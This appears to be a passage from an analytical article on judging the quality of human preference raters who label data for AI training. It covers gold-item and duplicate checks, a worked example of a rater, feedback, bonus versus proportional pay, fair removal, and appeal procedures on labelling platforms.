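When both scores are low, the fault may still lie with the project. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 US data workers by a union and the advocacy group TechEquity. Of these workers, 87% said they were regularly given tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those with a target time per task said it was often too short for accurate work. The survey covered many kinds of data work and may have attracted people with grievances, but the team can easily check training and target times in its own records before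 it blames a rater.

### A worked example

Marta, a hypothetical rater, has judged 400 comparisons a week for six weeks. She matched the gold answer on 84 of 120 gold items (70%) and repeated her earlier choice on 88 of 100 hidden duplicates (88%). Careful raters on her project average 92% on gold items and 80% on duplicates. The 95% intervals for her scores are 61–77% on gold items and 80–93% on duplicates, so she is consistent but low on gold, and she is unlikely to be guessing.

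The team sorts her 36 misses by the guideline behind each answer. Thirty of the 120 items depend on a rule against padding, and she missed 27 of them. She matched the gold answer on 81 of the other 90, or 90%. The team then checks the padding items and finds that good raters also tend to miss four of them. It suspends those four, which raises her score only to 84 of 116, or 72%.

A reviewer asks Marta how she chooses between a long response and a short one. She says she prefers the more complete one. She had trained on a version of the guidelines without the padding rule. The reviewer explains the rule with three retired gold items. Over the next four weeks, she matches the gold label on 17 of 20 new padding items and 54 of 60 others.

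She had judged 2,180 pairs before the retraining, not counting gold items and duplicates, and those judgements remain a problem. Relabelling all the pairs would take about 182 hours at five minutes each. Software finds 330 pairs in which she chose a much longer response, and other raters can judge those again in 27.5 hours. Reversing her choices would be a mistake, because some of the longer responses may have been better for other reasons.

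If Marta had repeated only 68 of her 100 choices, both scores would have been consistent with guessing on about 60% of pairs. The team would then have checked her speed and clicking patterns first.

### Choosing a remedy

| Response | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | A capable rater who misses particular points | Reveals gold items and can teach a reviewer's taste |
| Retraining | A misread guideline or an unfamiliar kind of task | Takes paid time and does little for someone who isn't trying |
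| Relabelling | Past errors in a group of pairs the team can identify | Costs as much as the original work |
| Weighting | A noisy rater whose choices still carry some information | Can reduce the influence of minority views |
| Bonuses | A capable rater who puts in too little effort | Encourages effort aimed at the test |
| Removal | Carelessness that persists after the other checks | Costs the rater their income, and the team may be wrong |

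Weighting gives a rater's choices less influence in training without discarding them. On a close pair, a half-careful rater leans only half as strongly towards the more popular response as a fully careful one. The random variation is about the same, so about four judgements from the half-careful rater provide as much information as one from the careful rater. A half-careful rater on full pay is an expensive source of data on close comparisons, even if the team weights their work correctly.

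Huang and colleagues' training method weights raters and also gives more influence to pairs on which annotators agree. They report better results than with widely used methods. Giving these pairs more influence makes sense if disagreement comes from mistakes. But if annotators disagree because their tastes differ, the assistant learns least from the pairs where people want different things, and a developer who hopes to serve those people should keep the disagreement in the data.

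### Visible gold and feedback

The best evidence on feedback comes from the Amazon face-labelling study by Hettiachchi and colleagues, which used 140 photographs. After a test photograph, workers saw the correct boxes next to their own, with a score for each. Accuracy was how closely a worker's boxes overlapped the correct ones, and a missed face scored zero.

| Design | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
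| No visible gold | 73.7% |
| Visible gold at the start only | 75.5% |
| Visible gold at a steady rate, about 20% of the work | 75.5% |
| Steady rate, with a bonus in place of a warning | 74.7% |
| Frequent at the start, then occasional | 75.7% |
| The same, with tiers, bonuses and blocking | 79.3% |

Combining early and regular tests barely changed the average, but it kept quality level as people did more work. Quality declined among workers who had seen gold only at the start. Regular tests alone also kept quality level, but they used about 20 gold items in a worker's first 100 tasks, compared with 11 for the combined pattern.

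The larger gain came in the last design, which attached consequences to the scores. Workers could see their running accuracy and quality tier at the top of the screen, and could earn a bonus for good work. A worker who failed a test photograph immediately got another one, and three failures in a row led to a block if the worker's average was also below the minimum. Because the researchers added all these features together, we can't tell which ones helped. Part of the gain may also come from removing weak workers rather than improving their work.

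Faces in photographs have correct positions, and the researchers left out ambiguous cases such as statues and cartoon characters, so showing a worker the edge of a face teaches them where it is. But a preference rater who is shown that the short condolence note "wins" may learn only that someone on the project likes short notes. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which the choice of training examples biased workers' later answers.

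A preference team should therefore give feedback only where it can name a rule, and should quote the rule with the answer. It can also check whether the feedback had side effects. Suppose a rater picks the shorter response in 50% of 400 ordinary pairs before the feedback and in 65% of 400 similar pairs afterwards. The 15-point rise has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If few of those pairs involved padding, the rater has learned to prefer shorter responses in general.

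Visible gold also lets workers see the official answer and object to it, so they can report faulty items that would otherwise keep lowering people's scores. This benefit should carry over to preference rating.

### Bonuses and proportional pay

A bonus gives raters a reason to take care, but also to work out how much care is enough to earn it. A team could pay $100 to anyone who matches at least 80 of 100 gold items, or it could pay $1 per match.

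| Rater's true accuracy | Chance of the $100 bonus | Average pay at $1 per match |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Over 99.9% | $95 |
| 90% | 99.9% | $90 |
| 85% | 93% | $85 |
| 80% | 56% | $80 |
| 75% | 15% | $75 |

A rater whose score falls from 95% to 90% loses almost nothing under the bonus scheme, but would lose $5 under proportional pay. On very clear gold items, that drop means the rater is guessing on another tenth of the work.

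Liu, Wang and colleagues analyse this behaviour with a principal–agent model, in which a company sets the pay and the rater then chooses the commitment level η that suits them best. The company can't see η, only the results on n monitored items. They define the gap as the difference between the company's payoff (the value of the data minus the pay) and what it would get if it could observe η directly. The gap arises mainly because raters dislike risk, so they need higher average pay to accept a job in which luck affects what they earn.

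For an all-or-nothing bonus, the argument runs as follows.

1. The rater raises η until a little more care would cost more in effort than it adds to the expected bonus.
2. Extra care has most effect on the chance of a bonus near the pass mark. As n grows, this region becomes narrower, in proportion to 1/√n.
3. The rater therefore settles only slightly above the mark, by an amount of order √(log n/n).
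4. At that level, the chance of missing the bonus through bad luck shrinks slowly, and so does the gap, which is of order 1/√(n log n).

Liu, Cai and colleagues contrast this with ordinary hypothesis testing, where the person being tested does not react. If η stayed a fixed distance above the mark, the chance of a wrong verdict would fall exponentially with n. But a rater who knows the test has become more reliable can let η fall towards the mark.

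Under proportional pay, the random part of the score averages out as n grows, and the gap is of order 1/n. Raising n from 100 to 400 cuts this gap to a quarter, but cuts the gap for the bonus only to about 44%. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no other pay scheme can shrink the gap faster than 1/n. These rates leave out constant factors, so they don't show which scheme is better at 20 or 50 items.

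The results depend on several assumptions:

- Raters are averse to risk, and each further increase in care costs them at least as much effort as the last.
- They can choose any level of care. If only a few levels existed, the gap for a bonus would shrink exponentially.
- Pay has upper and lower limits, and results on different items are independent.
- Better data is worth more to the company, but with no increase in the benefit from each further improvement.
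- The best level of care for the company is below 100%, because the last few points cost more than they are worth.

For raters who care only about average pay, the proportional scheme reaches the ideal at any n, because they don't need extra pay to accept risk. In every case, the company also has to know enough about raters' effort costs to set the rates.

Real raters can do more than choose how often to guess at random. If the company pays for repeat agreement, a rater who always picks the longer response earns full pay for almost no reading. Paying for accuracy on gold items rewards raters who can recognise those items. If the correct answers are uncertain, it also shifts money towards raters who share the taste of whoever set them.

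The Amazon study gives little support to either scheme in practice. Workers who could earn a bonus for accuracy did no better than those who got a warning. In another condition, workers received a flat 4 cents per photograph, then 4 cents afterwards for each correctly labelled face. That resembles proportional pay, yet accuracy fell to 59.5%. The researchers suspect that people were unwilling to put effort into a job with so little guaranteed pay. For preference raters, the safest arrangement seems to be a secure hourly wage with a small bonus for accuracy on gold items and no bonus for repeat agreement.

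### When removal is fair

Keeping a rater who guesses on half of 400 weekly comparisons adds 200 random labels to the data every week, and about 100 of them will be wrong if each pair has a clearly better response. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite studies in which noisy labels significantly harmed the trained model. Sabotage is worse, because deliberately wrong choices don't cancel out. The contractor who told Cox about choosing the worst response on purpose doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters, but a small project has too few raters to dilute the damage.

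Removing the wrong person is costly too. As the earlier false-alarm calculations showed, a short gold test with a fixed pass mark will fail some careful raters by chance. Workers in the Communications Workers of America survey earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, so a typical respondent would lose about $435 a week if removed. A quarter of them already relied on public assistance.

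More gold items reduce that kind of error, but they make it more certain that a careful rater will fail if some of the items depend on taste. Suppose 20 of 100 gold items depend on a taste for short answers, and a careful rater with the opposite taste misses all 20. If the rater matches the gold answer on 90% of the rest, they will average 72 and fail a pass mark of 77 about 96% of the time. An equally careful rater who likes short answers will almost never fail. If the team removes the first rater, it loses their views on every kind of comparison. Removing people for inconsistency can also change the results, as it did with the harm labels in the study by Ghafouri and colleagues.

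A rater with high repeat agreement and low gold accuracy should not lose work until someone has checked whether the guidelines settle the missed items. If they don't, the misses are disagreements and should not count against the rater.

If the team doubts a rater's work, it can keep paying the rater while holding their new judgements out of the training data, rather than immediately accepting their labels or dismissing them. A blind audit of 100 clear pairs takes an expert about eight hours, a quarter of the rater's working week.

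### Explanations and appeals

Published procedures differ in how much they tell the rater. Clickworker's *Quality assurance has excluded me from a project. Why?* says that the crowdwork platform automatically excludes people who get too many test questions wrong and uses only straightforward questions. That policy is easier to defend for tasks with right answers than for preferences. CrowdGen's *If I don’t pass qualification on my first try* says that people usually get only one attempt at a project's entry test.

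Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, hires people to compare and improve AI responses. According to its help page *Why have my projects been disabled or removed?*, which is hosted on an outside support site, software scores the assessments, and people who fall short get neither details nor a second attempt. Significant drops in accuracy can lead to permanent removal from a project. A separate Outlier form describes how workers can appeal account deactivation by emailing support, waiting four days and then escalating the case with a ticket number. HumanSignal offers its contractors more. Its *Conduct & confidentiality* page promises to explain what the company measures and which thresholds matter, and its *Removal, disputes & appeals* page lets contractors formally appeal quality decisions, rejected tasks and policy actions.

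Workers' accounts suggest that platforms can explain suspensions and removals poorly. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a person who compared pairs of AI answers for Outlier says the company suspended their account for a policy breach, didn't properly answer their questions and never paid the $20–30 they had earned. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but didn't answer its specific questions. In Glassdoor's *Deactivated without warning after being invited to a better project* (2026), an anonymous reviewer reports losing an Outlier account soon after receiving a quality rating of 5 out of 5. The alleged violations included lip-syncing, although the job was editing text. *Diamond Project Removed from Multimango* (2025) describes a worker losing access to a project while their dashboard showed a quality score of 1.56 against a target of 2.00, but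 the post doesn't establish that the score was the reason.

These accounts are one-sided, and people who left on good terms have less reason to post. Most of them also concern alleged policy breaches or unexplained removals, so they don't show how often honest raters lose their jobs because of planted items.

Companies have a reason for saying little. According to Cox, reviewers on OpenAI projects must not tell contractors why they suspect AI use, because people who know the signs can hide them more easily. Under the same instructions, reviewers must judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. Withholding reasons also protects gold items, but it leaves someone like Marta unable to point out that she trained on the wrong guidelines.

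The law may require a person to be involved in the decision to remove a rater. The legal scholar Adams-Prassl (2025) points to a right to a human decision in Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation and in the EU's Platform Work Directive, though he questions whether that right should exist. A manager who sees only the score that triggered the removal can do little more than approve it.

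A useful appeal needs a reviewer who did not write the gold items and who can see the rater's answers, the rule behind each item and how often good raters miss it. The rater should see some of the missed items and be able to explain their choices. The team must then retire the items it showed, and replacing five would take 2.5 to 25 hours at the rates calculated earlier, depending on how the team checks new gold. If the reviewer finds that an item was faulty, the team should offer work again to anyone whose corrected score would have passed.
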